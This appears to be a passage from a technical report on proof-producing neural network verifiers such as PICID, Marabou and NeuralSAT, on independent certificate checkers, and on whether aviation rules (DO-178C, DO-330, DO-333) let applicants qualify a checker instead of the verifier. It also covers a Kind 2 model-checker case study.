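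PICID also uses its proofs to shorten the search. When Marabou shows that a case is empty, PICID looks up which splits the proof relied on. In the previous section's worked example, one case had h₁ active and h₂ inactive. One way to refute it is to note that when h₂ is zero, y equals h₁, which is at most 2, so y cannot reach 2.5. This argument doesn't use the phase of h₁. From such a proof, PICID would record that h₂ cannot be inactive in any counterexample and would skip every other branch where it is, which can remove many branches in a large tree.

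The team tested PICID on four sets of queries from the verification competition: ACAS Xu, Cersyve (networks that certify the safety of control systems), SafeNLP (sentence classifiers) and MNIST (handwritten digit classifiers). The time limit was 90 minutes per query for ACAS Xu and MNIST and 30 minutes for the other two. The table gives the results for the parallel version, which ran on 16 processor cores.

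| | ACAS Xu | Cersyve | SafeNLP | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU units per network | 300 | 64–198 | 128 | 512–1,024 |
| "Holds" verdicts | 110 | 10 | 263 | 215 |
| Complete, valid proofs | 98 | 6 | 216 | 207 |
| Proofs with gaps | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid proofs | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks that ran out of time or memory | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No proof written | 0 | 0 | 46 | 8 |
| Average time to verify (seconds) | 618 | 158 | 124 | 520 |
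| Average time to check (seconds) | 1,014 | 71 | 244 | 263 |

Isac and colleagues report valid proofs in more than 99% of cases, which matches the 527 valid proofs among the 532 checks that ran to completion. But an applicant needs a certificate for every verdict, and 527 is only 88% of the 598 "holds" verdicts in the table. Most of the shortfall comes from the easiest queries, which have no certificate because PICID settled them while simplifying the problem, before it began to record a proof.

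Marabou tests each Farkas vector before writing it to the proof. If the test fails, it writes a step marked as unproven instead. Carcara then checks the rest of the proof and reports it as "holey", meaning that it has gaps. An applicant would have to treat that result as a rejection until another solver had filled the gap.

Writing Alethe proofs took 18% to 60% longer on "holds" queries than writing proofs in Marabou's own format. PICID's faster search more than offset the extra time. On the queries that every tool solved, it found proofs 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou with Alethe output, and 4 to 10 times as fast when it ran in parallel.

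Checking has become slower relative to verification since 2022. On ACAS Xu, the average check took longer than the average verification, though the check used one thread and the verifier used 16 cores. The team suspects that the verifier's parallel workers repeat one another's deductions, making the combined proof longer than necessary. Even so, checking 99 ACAS Xu proofs at an average of 1,014 seconds each takes about 28 hours on a single thread, a trivial amount of computing for an aircraft project.

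*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network. In separate work on proof minimisation, Isac and colleagues removed unused lemmas from Marabou's proofs, making them 37% to 82% smaller and cutting checking time by 30% to 88%. PICID includes a variant of this method that works backwards from each leaf and keeps only the lemmas on which the contradiction depends.

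Another idea is to prove the property for a smaller network that stands in for the original. The certificate then combines a proof that the smaller network satisfies the property with a proof that this result carries over to the original. An existing proof-producing verifier can supply the first proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2025) offers a method for producing the second, but describes the work as preliminary.

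PICID covers only networks with ReLU activations. Its developers expect it to be simple to extend to other piecewise-linear functions, which consist of straight segments. Marabou's own proof format already supports several of these. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid are harder, because no finite set of splits makes them linear.

### Certificates from the faster verifiers

PICID is slower than the leading verifiers mainly because it does not use their strongest technique, bound propagation through the whole network. Isac and colleagues left this technique out because its results are hard to turn into detailed proofs. NeuralSAT uses such methods and still produces a certificate. The certificate, in the APTP format, lists the cases, and the checker does the arithmetic.

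The PICID team ran NeuralSAT on the same 180 ACAS Xu queries. It answered all of them, with 135 "holds" verdicts at an average of 76 seconds each. NeuralSAT's checker confirmed 58 of those 135 verdicts and ran out of time or memory on 22. The other 55 had no proof to check. On the queries that every tool solved, NeuralSAT took 49 seconds on average and its checker took 731. NeuralSAT saves work by writing a short file, but much of that work shifts to the checker.

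This comparison comes from a competing team, which says that technical problems limited it to one benchmark. NeuralSAT's own developers report better results in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, where their checker significantly outperformed earlier work in tests on 16 networks. But the checker still relies on Gurobi, which computes with rounded numbers.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a more detailed certificate format for tools of this kind. The verifier would write a small certificate for each propagation step, with multipliers stored as exact fractions, and the certificates would be combined as the verifier refines the problem. Any solver could produce them, and the checker would need only exact arithmetic.

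Checkers verified in a proof assistant offer stronger guarantees, but on smaller networks. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) present a checker for Marabou's proofs, written and verified in the proof assistant Imandra. The PICID paper describes it as the only formally verified checker for such proofs that its authors know of. The checker does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, so Marabou has to run without them, which limits it to small networks.

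PICID's proofs may offer a way around that restriction. Existing tools can translate Alethe proofs into Isabelle, another proof assistant, and some of the format's rules into a third, Rocq. An applicant could use Carcara for everyday work and recheck the final proofs in Isabelle, although the PICID experiments used only Carcara. The Rocq-NN-Roll Prover is a complete verifier written and proved correct in Rocq. It would make certificates unnecessary, but according to Isac and colleagues it can handle only a few neurons.

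### What verifiers achieve without proofs

The annual competition shows how much an applicant gives up by insisting on certificates. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports results for thirteen tools on 3,373 queries in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, including 1,982 on which the property holds. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a newcomer called Vibecheck solved every ACAS Xu query within the time limit of 116 seconds per query.

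The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 of its properties, which require the classification to stay the same when anywhere from one pixel to all of them change slightly. The largest network in PICID's tests is more than 300 times smaller, with four hidden layers of 256 units, or about 400,000 weights. The competition also includes vision transformers and networks with sigmoid and trigonometric functions, which PICID cannot handle.

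The competition neither requires nor rewards proofs. A correct "holds" verdict earns the same score however the tool reached it, so a tool that spends time recording a proof gains no points and risks missing the time limit. SobolBox bases its "holds" verdicts on sampling, and it received credit for 204 of them in 2026, including 115 on ACAS Xu. The organisers describe a requirement for proofs as a longer-term goal.

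Researchers at Stony Brook University built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second with no penalties, scoring 2,279 to the winner's 2,344. A program written this way is unlikely to come with the records that TQL-4 requires, so proofs may soon matter more. If such a program produced certificates, a reviewer could check them without knowing who or what had written it.

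### Wrong "holds" verdicts

Competition penalties are a misleading measure of how often verifiers wrongly report that a property holds, because the 2026 count of incorrect results also includes missing and invalid counterexamples. Of the 1,135 penalised results in the main track, 955 came from one new tool, Agate. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

Two of the benchmarks test soundness more directly. For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 logic formulas with known answers and encoded each as a network. Half of the properties hold and half fail. Four tools answered all 100 correctly. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier built on α,β-CROWN's bound-propagation library, received 14 penalties.

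The other benchmark, SoundnessBench, comes from the α,β-CROWN team. Some of its 60 queries contain planted counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find. These are likely to expose a verifier that wrongly rules out part of the input set. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark and α,β-CROWN received one. The published scores do not separate penalties for wrong "holds" verdicts from those for faulty counterexamples.

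The PICID experiments give the clearest example of what a certificate can catch. On one Cersyve query, PICID returned "holds" although Marabou had found a counterexample showing that the property fails. PICID's proof had gaps, which marked the parts of the search where the error could lie. A reviewer who insisted on a complete proof would have rejected the verdict even without the counterexample. Carcara also found PICID's proofs invalid for two other Cersyve queries that no other tool in the test had reported as "holds". Those two properties may still be true, but PICID had not proved them.

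On the competition's 200 vision transformer queries, a tool called ACT returned "holds" every time and received full marks. The next best, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT's answers may all be correct, but the designers warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers, because they removed most of the queries for which they could find counterexamples. No tool produced a counterexample that contradicted ACT, so its answers were accepted without the certificates that would have settled whether each was correct.

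### What an applicant can certify for a network like ACAS Xu

Of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, 45 have counterexamples, which need no certificate. PICID produces complete, valid proofs for 98 of the other 135, or 73%. In the 2022 experiment, 97 proofs passed at the first attempt, though probably under different time limits. The main gain since then is that an independent program now checks the proofs using exact arithmetic.

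Of the remaining 37 queries, PICID did not settle 25 within 90 minutes. It wrote proofs for the other 12, but Carcara ran out of time or memory on 11 of them, and the last had gaps. Longer runs and more memory should allow an applicant to certify some of the 36 queries that hit a limit, and cvc5 may be able to fill the gaps in the last proof, as it did for the 77 leaves in 2022. If a query is still too hard, the applicant can divide its input box into smaller boxes and certify each one. PICID's parallel version already splits queries into simpler ones and joins the results into a single proof.

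An applicant could sensibly use a fast verifier during development and PICID at the end. The fast verifier finds failing properties within seconds, while the network is still easy to retrain. Once the network is final, the applicant can leave PICID running for as long as it takes.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond ACAS Xu. The Collins Aerospace networks for estimating remaining useful life have up to 262,000 parameters, and seven tools solved all 62 of their queries in the 2026 competition. They use only ReLU activations, so PICID's method should apply to them in principle, but its tests did not include them. The MNIST results are a reason for caution, because PICID settled only about half of the 540 queries, and each property needs nine of these queries to succeed.

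Even a complete PICID proof leaves out the simplification of the network and the property. Like Marabou in 2022, PICID does this before it starts recording, and Carcara checks the proof against the simplified query. Isac and colleagues acknowledge that this step needs a separate analysis. Until a verifier can record the simplification too, the applicant has to show by other means that the simplified query has a solution whenever the original does.

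## Do the aviation rules let an applicant check a tool's output instead of qualifying the tool?

In principle, an applicant who verifies a tool's output does not have to qualify the tool. Section 12.2.1 of DO-178C requires qualification when an applicant uses a tool to eliminate, reduce or automate one of the document's processes "without its output being verified". The rule applies to every kind of tool, including neural network verifiers. But a verifier's output may be a single word, and it is not obvious what verifying that word would involve.

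In DO-178C, verification means the reviews, analyses and tests that section 6 describes. Pothon explains in his 2015 paper on dissimilar tools that an applicant can combine these with automated checks by other tools, provided that together they satisfy every objective that applies to the output. A tool that performs such a check also automates a verification process, so section 12.2.1 requires the applicant to qualify it if nobody verifies its output. In that case the applicant still has to qualify a tool, but it can be a small checker instead of a large verifier.

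According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009*, DO-330 also requires developers to qualify the tools they use to build or verify a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool, unless someone verifies the output of those tools. If a checker needed TQL-4 and its developers relied on a proof assistant to verify it, they would have to qualify the proof assistant or have its output verified.

### How much weight each text carries

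Section 12.2.1 is an applicant's strongest support because the FAA and EASA have endorsed it. Their advisory documents on airborne software both describe section 12.2 of DO-178C, together with DO-330, as an acceptable method for tool qualification. Neither document discusses using one tool to check another, so neither specifies how thorough the check has to be. The FAA adds that an applicant who uses its circular must follow it in all applicable respects, so the applicant cannot claim the exemption without meeting its condition.

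DO-330 gives more detailed advice in an appendix of frequently asked questions, where FAQ D.7 covers using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. This advice has less standing, however, and Pothon's 2013 paper notes that none of the answers counts as new guidance. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a manual for the agency's own engineers, distinguishes guidance, which makes recommendations, from supporting information, which helps the reader understand them.

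The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, produced two further texts, *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) and *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017). According to RTCA's web page *Forum for Aeronautical Software*, such topic papers are not the official policy of RTCA, EUROCAE or any authority. An applicant can cite them to show how experienced practitioners read the rules, but an authority may read the rules differently.

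These texts will probably stay in force for some time. EUROCAE's *Aviation Software Standards*, the page of the working group that maintains the documents, gives June 2029 as the target for a revised DO-330 and lists no revision of DO-333, the formal methods supplement. An FAA status report (2025) mentions a possible successor to the agency's advisory circular, in connection with a new document on commercial and open-source software.

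### Confirming the activity

FTP1055 responds to a concern from the unmanned aircraft community that qualification was limiting its choice of tools. The Forum for Aeronautical Software distinguishes four cases:

- The applicant does not use the tool to show compliance with an objective. The tool needs no qualification.
- The tool could introduce an error (criterion 1). It needs no qualification if the applicant verifies its output independently of the tool.
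- The tool could only fail to detect an error (criterion 2 or 3). It needs no qualification if the applicant independently verifies its output, "including confirmation of the activity" that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates.
- In all other cases, the tool needs qualification.

A fast verifier used only during development needs no qualification, because the applicant doesn't use its verdicts as certification evidence. But if the applicant offers as evidence a verdict that a property holds, the verifier is a tool that could fail to detect an error, and someone has to confirm the verification activity as well as its output.

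The Forum does not explain why it adds this requirement for verification tools. A plausible reason is that their most dangerous mistake is an omission, which leaves no trace in the output, whereas a code generator's mistakes are in the code, where a reviewer can find them. For example, if a program checks source code against a coding standard and reports three violations, a reviewer can confirm that all three are genuine but has to examine the source code to find out whether the program missed a fourth.

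For most verification tools, confirming the activity means repeating the work, which leaves little reason to use the tool. A verifier that writes certificates is an exception, because a much simpler program can confirm the result by checking the certificate.

An applicant could try to verify a "holds" verdict in several ways:

| What the applicant does | What it confirms | Does it confirm the activity? |
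|---|---|---|
| Reads the result file again | The verifier returned "holds" | No |
| Inspects the run's log | The intended version ran on the intended files and finished | No |
| Runs the verifier again | The result is repeatable | No |
| Runs the network on sampled inputs | None of those inputs violates the property | Only for those inputs |
| Checks a complete certificate | No input that the query allows violates the property | Yes, for the query |

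Rereading the verdict cannot reveal an error because a correct verdict and a wrong one look the same. The log and the second run can help show, for example, that nobody mixed up two files, but they provide no evidence about the inputs reported as ruled out. Only the certificate gives a reason why each part of the input set contains no violation.

Neither topic paper mentions proof certificates, so the last row of the table is an inference from the Forum's wording. An authority could object that the checker doesn't confirm what the verifier did, because it never repeats the verifier's search. This objection seems weak. The applicant would otherwise have to establish that the property holds for every input in the set, and the search is only a way to find an argument for that. If every leaf is empty and the leaves cover the whole input set, the property holds for the query no matter how the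 verifier found the tree.

A better objection is that the activity includes producing the query as well as answering it. The applicant starts with a requirement in words and a trained network in a file, and something has to translate them into mathematics. If the verifier does this, it automates a step that a certificate about the resulting query does not confirm. The applicant then has to verify the translation in another way, such as by reviewing it or generating the query with a separate program. PICID leaves a similar gap because it simplifies the network and the property without recording the simplification. A checked certificate therefore satisfies the Forum's condition only for the steps that follow the query the checker reads.

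The check must also be complete. A checker that skips lemmas or accepts a proof with gaps confirms only part of the activity. The rule concerns the output the applicant relies on, so every property needs its own accepted certificate, however good the verifier's record on other properties.

### DO-330's conditions for checking one tool with another

FAQ D.7 gives the most specific advice on using a qualified tool to check an unqualified tool's output. Pothon's 2013 paper lists four things for the applicant to consider: whether the check covers all the objectives that apply to that output, how the applicant operates the qualified tool, whether one mistake could affect both tools, and whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the qualified one.

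#### Coverage of the objectives

Coverage is a serious problem for code generators because source code must satisfy many objectives, including some that a comparison program cannot assess. Coverage is easier to handle for a verifier because its output is a claim about a network, and the applicant decides which objectives to support with that claim.

An applicant could treat the trained network as part of the software's detailed design and use a certificate to show that the network complies with one higher-level requirement. DO-178C also has objectives for the design's accuracy and consistency, compatibility with the target computer, conformance to standards and traceability to the requirements. An accepted certificate would not satisfy most of these objectives, but neither would a fully qualified verifier's result. The checker needs to cover only what the applicant uses the verifier's result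 to show, and it can do this for compliance with a stated property.

Pothon points out that verifying the output of an unqualified code generator does not earn as much credit as qualifying the generator. In particular, the applicant cannot use the unqualified generator to reduce testing, because qualification can include activities equivalent to some of those tests, and otherwise nobody performs them. By the same reasoning, an applicant who wants to skip tests because the checker accepted a certificate has to base the justification on the checker's qualification, and the checker would then fall under criterion 2.

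#### Operating conditions

The qualified tool must run in the configuration that the applicant qualified. For a certificate checker, this means fixing the program version, turning on every optional check and treating any answer other than full acceptance as a rejection. The applicant must also control which query the checker reads. A script that allows no other settings makes these conditions easy to meet, but an engineer could also easily break them, for example by turning off lemma checking.

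#### Protection between the tools

DO-330's glossary defines protection as a mechanism that prevents one tool function from adversely affecting another. Pothon adds that the applicant should show that neither tool can modify the other's output, particularly if both run on the same workstation.

A certificate checker is well suited to this because it needs only a file from the verifier. The applicant can copy the certificate to another computer, take the query from a protected archive and run the checker there. The verifier then cannot overwrite the query, change the checker's memory or write a false "accepted" message. Its only remaining way to interfere is through the certificate, which could contain malformed data that makes the checker misbehave. The checker must therefore reject anything that does not follow the format exactly.

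Marabou's original checker is harder to defend because it is part of the same program as the verifier, so a memory error in the search could corrupt the data that the checking code uses. In a 2013 paper, Pothon describes how an applicant can separate the functions of a single tool, by partitioning them in memory and time or by deactivating some of them. He adds that protection must be stronger where an objective has to be satisfied with independence, which DO-178C requires for many verification objectives at the highest software levels. If the checker runs as a separate program, the applicant doesn't have to show that functions within one tool are adequately separated.

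#### Common-cause errors

A common-cause error is one mistake that affects both the verifier and the checker. FAQ D.7, as Pothon quotes it, gives two examples of ways to avoid such errors. One is independent development, with separate people building the two tools in separate projects. They may work for the same organisation, but showing their independence may take more development records than qualification normally requires. The other is to use a different technical approach for each tool. The FAQ compares this to algebra, where one procedure finds an answer and another confirms it.

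The comparison fits certificate checking closely. Solving x³ − 2x − 4 = 0 takes some work, but confirming that x = 2 is a solution only requires calculating that 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. Farkas multipliers allow the same kind of check for a claim that no solution exists.

A different approach does not rule out every shared mistake, because both programs still need the same facts about ReLU. Under one rule in Marabou's format, if a unit's input z is at most a positive number c, then its output h is also at most c. Suppose a developer leaves out the condition that c must be positive in both programs. In a branch where z ≤ −1, the faulty rule gives h ≤ −1. But h can never be negative, so the branch appears to be empty even when it contains a violation. The verifier would write a false proof and the checker would accept it. Two separate teams could also make this mistake if they both copied the rule from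 a paper with a misprint.

The checkers that researchers have built so far differ in how well they would meet the condition:

| Checker | Development | Technical approach | What it shares with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's built-in checker | Same project | Checks recorded vectors instead of searching | The program itself |
| The Imandra checker for Marabou's proofs | Separate program, overlapping team | Checks recorded vectors; formally verified | Some of the people, and the format's rules |
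| Carcara, for PICID's proofs | Different developers | Checks proof steps in exact arithmetic | The query after PICID's simplification |
| The APTP checker, for NeuralSAT's proofs | Same team | Solves each listed case again | Gurobi |

On this condition, Carcara with PICID is the strongest combination. The APTP checker is the weakest of the separate programs, because Pothon holds that dissimilar tools cannot share code components such as libraries. He also doubts whether two tools written in the same language count as dissimilar, since they depend on the same compiler or interpreter. A strict reading of his view would rule out many convenient combinations. But FAQ D.7 presents its two forms of avoidance as options, so an applicant whose checker works in a clearly different way can argue that it meets the condition even if some of the same people wrote both tools.

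Independence also matters less for a certificate checker than for two tools that do the same job. If the checker is correct, no mistake in the verifier, whatever its cause, can lead to the acceptance of a false property. Independence helps only if the checker has a bug, by making the verifier less likely to produce the kind of faulty proof that the checker fails to reject.

### Why a second verifier is not enough

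An applicant who wants to avoid certificates might run two verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, and accept a property when both return "holds". DO-330 appears to allow this, since its section 11.5, on alternative methods for tool qualification, gives dissimilar tools as an example.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software rejects that reading in FTP1018. It explains that an alternative method is another way to satisfy DO-330's objectives after the applicant has determined the TQL. Using two tools affects the earlier decision about whether each tool needs qualification and at what level. The applicant has to make that decision under section 12.2 of DO-178C and then meet DO-330's objectives for any tool that still needs qualification.

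An applicant should therefore argue that the verifier needs no qualification because a qualified certificate checker verifies its output. If the applicant instead described the checker as an alternative method of qualifying the verifier, the verifier would still have a tool qualification level, and the applicant would have to show that it met every objective for that level. Pothon recommends setting out any such argument in the plan for software aspects of certification, where the applicant proposes its approach to the authority, and submitting it as early as possible.

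Pothon argues that an applicant gets no credit for using an unqualified verification tool if nobody verifies its output, and that adding more such tools does not change this: "n x 0 = 0 for any n". He says at least one tool has to be qualified at TQL-5, and the applicant then does not need the others. This is his own view. The Forum discussed his proposed paper on the subject, but failed to reach a consensus and dropped it as outside its scope.

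Under ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems, an applicant can sometimes develop two independent items to level B instead of level A when they share a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Pothon argues that this does not carry over to tools. Redundant software is on board, where one item can contain the effects of another's failure. Two tools on the ground change only the process that produces a single piece of software, so the applicant has to analyse what an error in each tool could do to that software.

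Pothon's arithmetic follows from the rules in section 12.2.1, but it understates the evidence that two agreeing verifiers provide. Their agreement makes an error less likely, and Pothon accepts that a second unqualified tool can help to find mistakes. If each verifier wrongly accepted one false property in a hundred, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in ten thousand. But an applicant cannot assume independence, because verifiers use similar bounding methods and sometimes the same underlying software, such as Gurobi.

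Pothon does mention an exception, which is that authorities have sometimes accepted two unqualified tools for simple, systematic tasks such as comparing a file of new test results with a file of old ones. File comparison programs are so widely used that qualification tests would be unlikely to find any remaining errors. Neural network verifiers, by contrast, are complex and new and have few users.

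He also sees a possible benefit for criterion 2 tools at software levels A and B, where an applicant might qualify two dissimilar tools at TQL-5 instead of one at TQL-4. This could help an applicant who wants to use proofs to reduce testing but cannot get development records from a university group. The applicant would need two verifiers that can each settle every query, and would have to freeze and qualify both.

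A certificate checker examines the reasons for the first verifier's verdict, whereas a second verifier would only produce another verdict that needs verification as much as the first. The checker cannot settle a hard query alone, but it does not need to, so it can be far simpler than either verifier. Pothon is right that one tool has to be qualified anyway, but that is not a reason to reject the checker, because the applicant's aim is to choose which program to qualify. If the checker were unqualified too, his objection would hold, and an accepted certificate would earn no credit.

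The APTP checker blurs this distinction because it has to solve each listed case itself. It would still confirm the activity, as long as the applicant qualified both the checker and its optimiser.

### Showing that the method is sound

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, still applies when the applicant verifies a tool's output. The FAA and EASA both expect an applicant who uses formal methods to apply DO-333 alongside DO-178C and to describe in the certification plan how the two fit together. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, quotes the draft's key provisions, under which the applicant should justify the soundness of each formal analysis method, assess any supporting tool under the qualification rules, and show that each formal statement is a conservative representation of the requirement it stands for. A representation is conservative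 if everything true of it is also true of the original.

Joyce, who belonged to the subgroup that wrote the supplement, was unsure what evidence of soundness an authority should receive. He listed four things that might need it: the formalism, the software tools, any axioms added to the formalism, and the assumptions about the subject matter. For certificates in Marabou's format, each of these has a fairly definite counterpart:

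- The formalism is the rule for adding up inequalities, together with the rule that the branches of a split must cover every case. Both have short proofs.
- The tool is the checker, whose correctness is a matter for its qualification.
- The added axioms are the rules for deducing bounds through a ReLU, and a reviewer can verify each of them by considering positive and negative inputs separately.
- The main assumption is that the query describes the network. A query in exact arithmetic is not automatically a conservative representation of a network that rounds its results.

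If the applicant relies on the checker, the method that needs justification is arguably the checker's set of proof rules rather than the verifier's search. The verifier could then choose units to split by guesswork, use sampling to direct its search, or follow a heuristic that nobody can justify, as long as the checker accepted the resulting proof. Without a checker, the applicant would have to justify every bounding method that contributed to the verdict, including any the developers added later. But the draft refers to "each formal analysis method", so a cautious authority might ask about the verifier's method as well.

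MathWorks sells a kit for qualifying its own verification tools. The kit contains plans, operational requirements, test procedures and references that support the soundness of the formal methods. A supplier of a certificate checker could offer a similar kit. The checker's soundness argument might be a few pages long, and a machine-checked proof like the one for the Imandra checker could support it.

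### The rules for electronic hardware and cars

DO-254, the counterpart of DO-178C for airborne electronic hardware, contains a similar exemption. According to AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction*, a page from an aviation consultancy, both documents require qualification unless someone verifies the tool's output. DO-254 calls this an independent assessment of the output. For a verification tool, it accepts a manual review or a comparison with the results of a separate tool that can do the same job. This is more lenient than Pothon's reading of the software rules, because two verifiers that agree could count as an independent assessment. An applicant who implemented a network directly in a custom chip might therefore have an option that is not available for software.

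ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses a graded test instead of a yes-or-no one. The tool's user first asks whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If so, the user rates how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or detect the malfunction, which the standard calls tool error detection. With the highest of three ratings, the tool needs no qualification. A carmaker could argue that a certificate checker justifies this rating for the verifier, since it examines every "holds" verdict before anyone relies on it. The checker would then be classified the same way, and it would probably need qualification because no later step would be likely to catch a wrongly accepted proof.

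## What happened when this route was tried on a model checker?

Between 2014 and 2016, Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa tried both routes on Kind 2, the university's open-source model checker, in a NASA study that Wagner and colleagues wrote up in 2017. In one case study, the team prepared a conventional qualification package for Kind 2. In the other, Kind 2 generated proofs, and the team examined whether an applicant could qualify the proof checker instead of Kind 2. The qualification was simulated, so the study shows how much of the evidence engineers could assemble, but not whether an authority would have accepted it.

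### How Kind 2 proves a property

Kind 2 reads models written in Lustre, a language for programs that repeat one step indefinitely, each time reading inputs, updating memory and producing outputs. Much avionics logic works this way, including one of Cofer's examples, the mode selection logic in a flight guidance system. A requirement there might be that exactly one mode is active at every step. A proof has to cover runs of any length, so Kind 2 uses induction.

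Suppose a program outputs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, where each number is the sum of the previous two, and the property is that every output is positive. One positive output does not guarantee that the next is positive, but two consecutive positive outputs do, because the next output is their sum. The first two outputs are positive, so the property is 2-inductive. In general, a property is k-inductive if it holds for the first k steps and, whenever it holds for k steps in a row, also holds at the next.

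Some true properties are not k-inductive for any k. One example is a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2, with the property that it never equals 5. Assuming the counter avoided 5 for the last k steps does not prove that it will avoid 5 on the next one, because it could have just passed through 1 and 3. The stronger statement that the counter is always even is 1-inductive, and it implies the property.

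Kind 2's certificate consists of the number k and a statement φ. For the counter, k is 1 and φ is "the counter is even". Finding a suitable φ is the hard part, and Kind 2 runs several search methods in parallel to do it. Checking the certificate means confirming three things:

- φ holds for the first k steps.
- If φ holds for k steps in a row, it holds at the next step.
- φ implies the property.

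A general-purpose solver such as CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, can prove each of these. But Mebsout and Tinelli acknowledge in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems* that this only moves the burden of trust from the model checker to the solver. In *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, Tinelli (2015) puts the major solvers at 100,000 to 250,000 lines of code and notes that users still find bugs in mature ones. The Iowa team therefore had CVC4 write out a proof of each statement. Kind 2 combines these proofs into one file in the LFSC format, and a separate program, the LFSC checker, reads it.

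The LFSC checker reads its proof rules from text files instead of having them built in, and tests whether each step of a proof follows from one of them. Tinelli gave its size as about 3,500 lines of C++ in 2015. A year later, Mebsout and Tinelli gave 5,300 lines, plus 444 lines of rules. With Marabou's proof format, a new way of deducing bounds requires a change to the checker, but with LFSC it would require only a new rule in a text file. The applicant would still have to justify that rule, because a single unsound rule can make the checker accept a false claim.

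### Gaps in the proofs

The rule files in the 2016 version contained an unsound rule, `trust_f`, which let a proof assert any formula without justification. CVC4 used it wherever it could not yet produce a real proof. In the talk *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers*, Mebsout and Tinelli (2016) located these gaps in the solver's arithmetic and in the simplification it performs before searching.

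The gaps could cover an entire proof. The slides for that talk show such a proof for a small Lustre program that detects when an input switches from false to true. In each of the proof's three parts, `trust_f` asserts "false" outright, and the required contradiction follows from that. Those lines never use the formula that CVC4 was supposed to refute, so the LFSC checker would accept the same lines for a property that fails.

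Mebsout and Tinelli described the rule as a temporary limitation of proofs from CVC4, but proofs from its successor, cvc5, still have gaps. According to *Proof Certificates*, a page of Kind 2's manual, they contain unproven "trust" steps by default. One option makes the gaps smaller, though probably more numerous, and produces proofs that are orders of magnitude larger. In the manual's example, which uses the default settings, a successful check ends with the message "Valid LFSC proof!", so the message evidently does not mean that the proof is complete. An applicant could remove the trust rule from the rule files so that the checker would reject any proof that used it. Carcara handles this better because it reports a PICID proof with gaps as "holey".

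### Comparing two translations of the model

Even a complete LFSC proof is about logical formulas, but the applicant's model is written in Lustre. Kind 2's front end simplifies the model as it translates it into formulas, for example by removing parts that do not affect the property. Mebsout and Tinelli decided not to prove the front end correct, because that would take enormous effort and any change to the program would require new proofs.

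They instead compared Kind 2's translation with JKind's, a Lustre model checker from Rockwell Collins. Kind 2 combines the two translations into one system that gives both the same inputs, then tries to prove that they agree at every step on whether the original property is true. This proof produces its own certificate, which goes through CVC4 and the LFSC checker like the other certificate. The proof does not use Kind 2's front end, because the combined system is already in the tool's internal form.

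Comparing the text of the two translations would not work, because JKind and Kind 2 can express the same behavior in different formulas. In one of the team's examples, the model outputs 1 at the first step and, after that, the larger of its previous output and the sum of its current inputs. JKind translates this into a single formula that covers every step, with a switch for the first. Kind 2 uses separate formulas and an extra variable that marks the first step.

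Mebsout and Tinelli state that this comparison provides evidence that the translation is correct but does not guarantee it. If both front ends mistranslate a Lustre construct in the same way, their outputs match and the proof succeeds. The assumption that they share no such defect is therefore part of the trusted base, along with the LFSC checker and its rules. The assumption is reasonable because different teams wrote the two programs in different languages, but JKind was inspired by Kind, the earlier version of Kind 2, so the tools are not fully independent.

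The comparison relies on the same kind of argument as running two verifiers and accepting a property when they agree. The argument is stronger here because the comparison covers every possible input to the model, whereas two verifiers only have to agree on a one-word verdict. Suppliers of railway verification tools had already used the technique.

### Proving, certifying and checking times

In 2015, Tinelli reported results for 13 models. CVC4 checked the certificates for the ten smaller ones in less than six seconds each. The other three were much harder. The table gives times in seconds for these three and some of the smaller ones.

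| Model | Proving the property | k | Conditions in φ | Producing the certificate | Checking the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active-standby | 7.9 | 1 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| pid | 8.7 | 24 | 1 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| triangle_peg_impossible | 7.5 | 9 | 1 | 20.2 | 5.7 |
| WBS | 806 | 26 | 91 | 866 | 2,036 |
| Leader_Selection | 1,247 | 41 | 31 | 1,026 | 4,049 |
| Pilot_Flying | 3,342 | 52 | 83 | 5,581 | 10,628 |

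For the three large models, checking took between 2.5 and 3.2 times as long as proving. Kind 2 proved the Pilot_Flying property in 56 minutes, but producing and checking its certificate took another four and a half hours. These checks used Z3, another general-purpose solver, so the times do not include writing a detailed proof or running the LFSC checker on it.

A large k is one likely reason for the slow checks. Mebsout and Tinelli note that both the number of cases in the base check and the time for each case grow with k, so the total time grows with the square of k. Kind 2 therefore tries to simplify a certificate before passing it on. It looks for a smaller k that still works, then removes conditions that the proof does not need. In Mebsout and Tinelli's 2016 tests, simplification made φ smaller for 42% of the models, by 74% on average. In one case it removed 236 of 243 conditions, and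 in another it cut k from 36 to 2.

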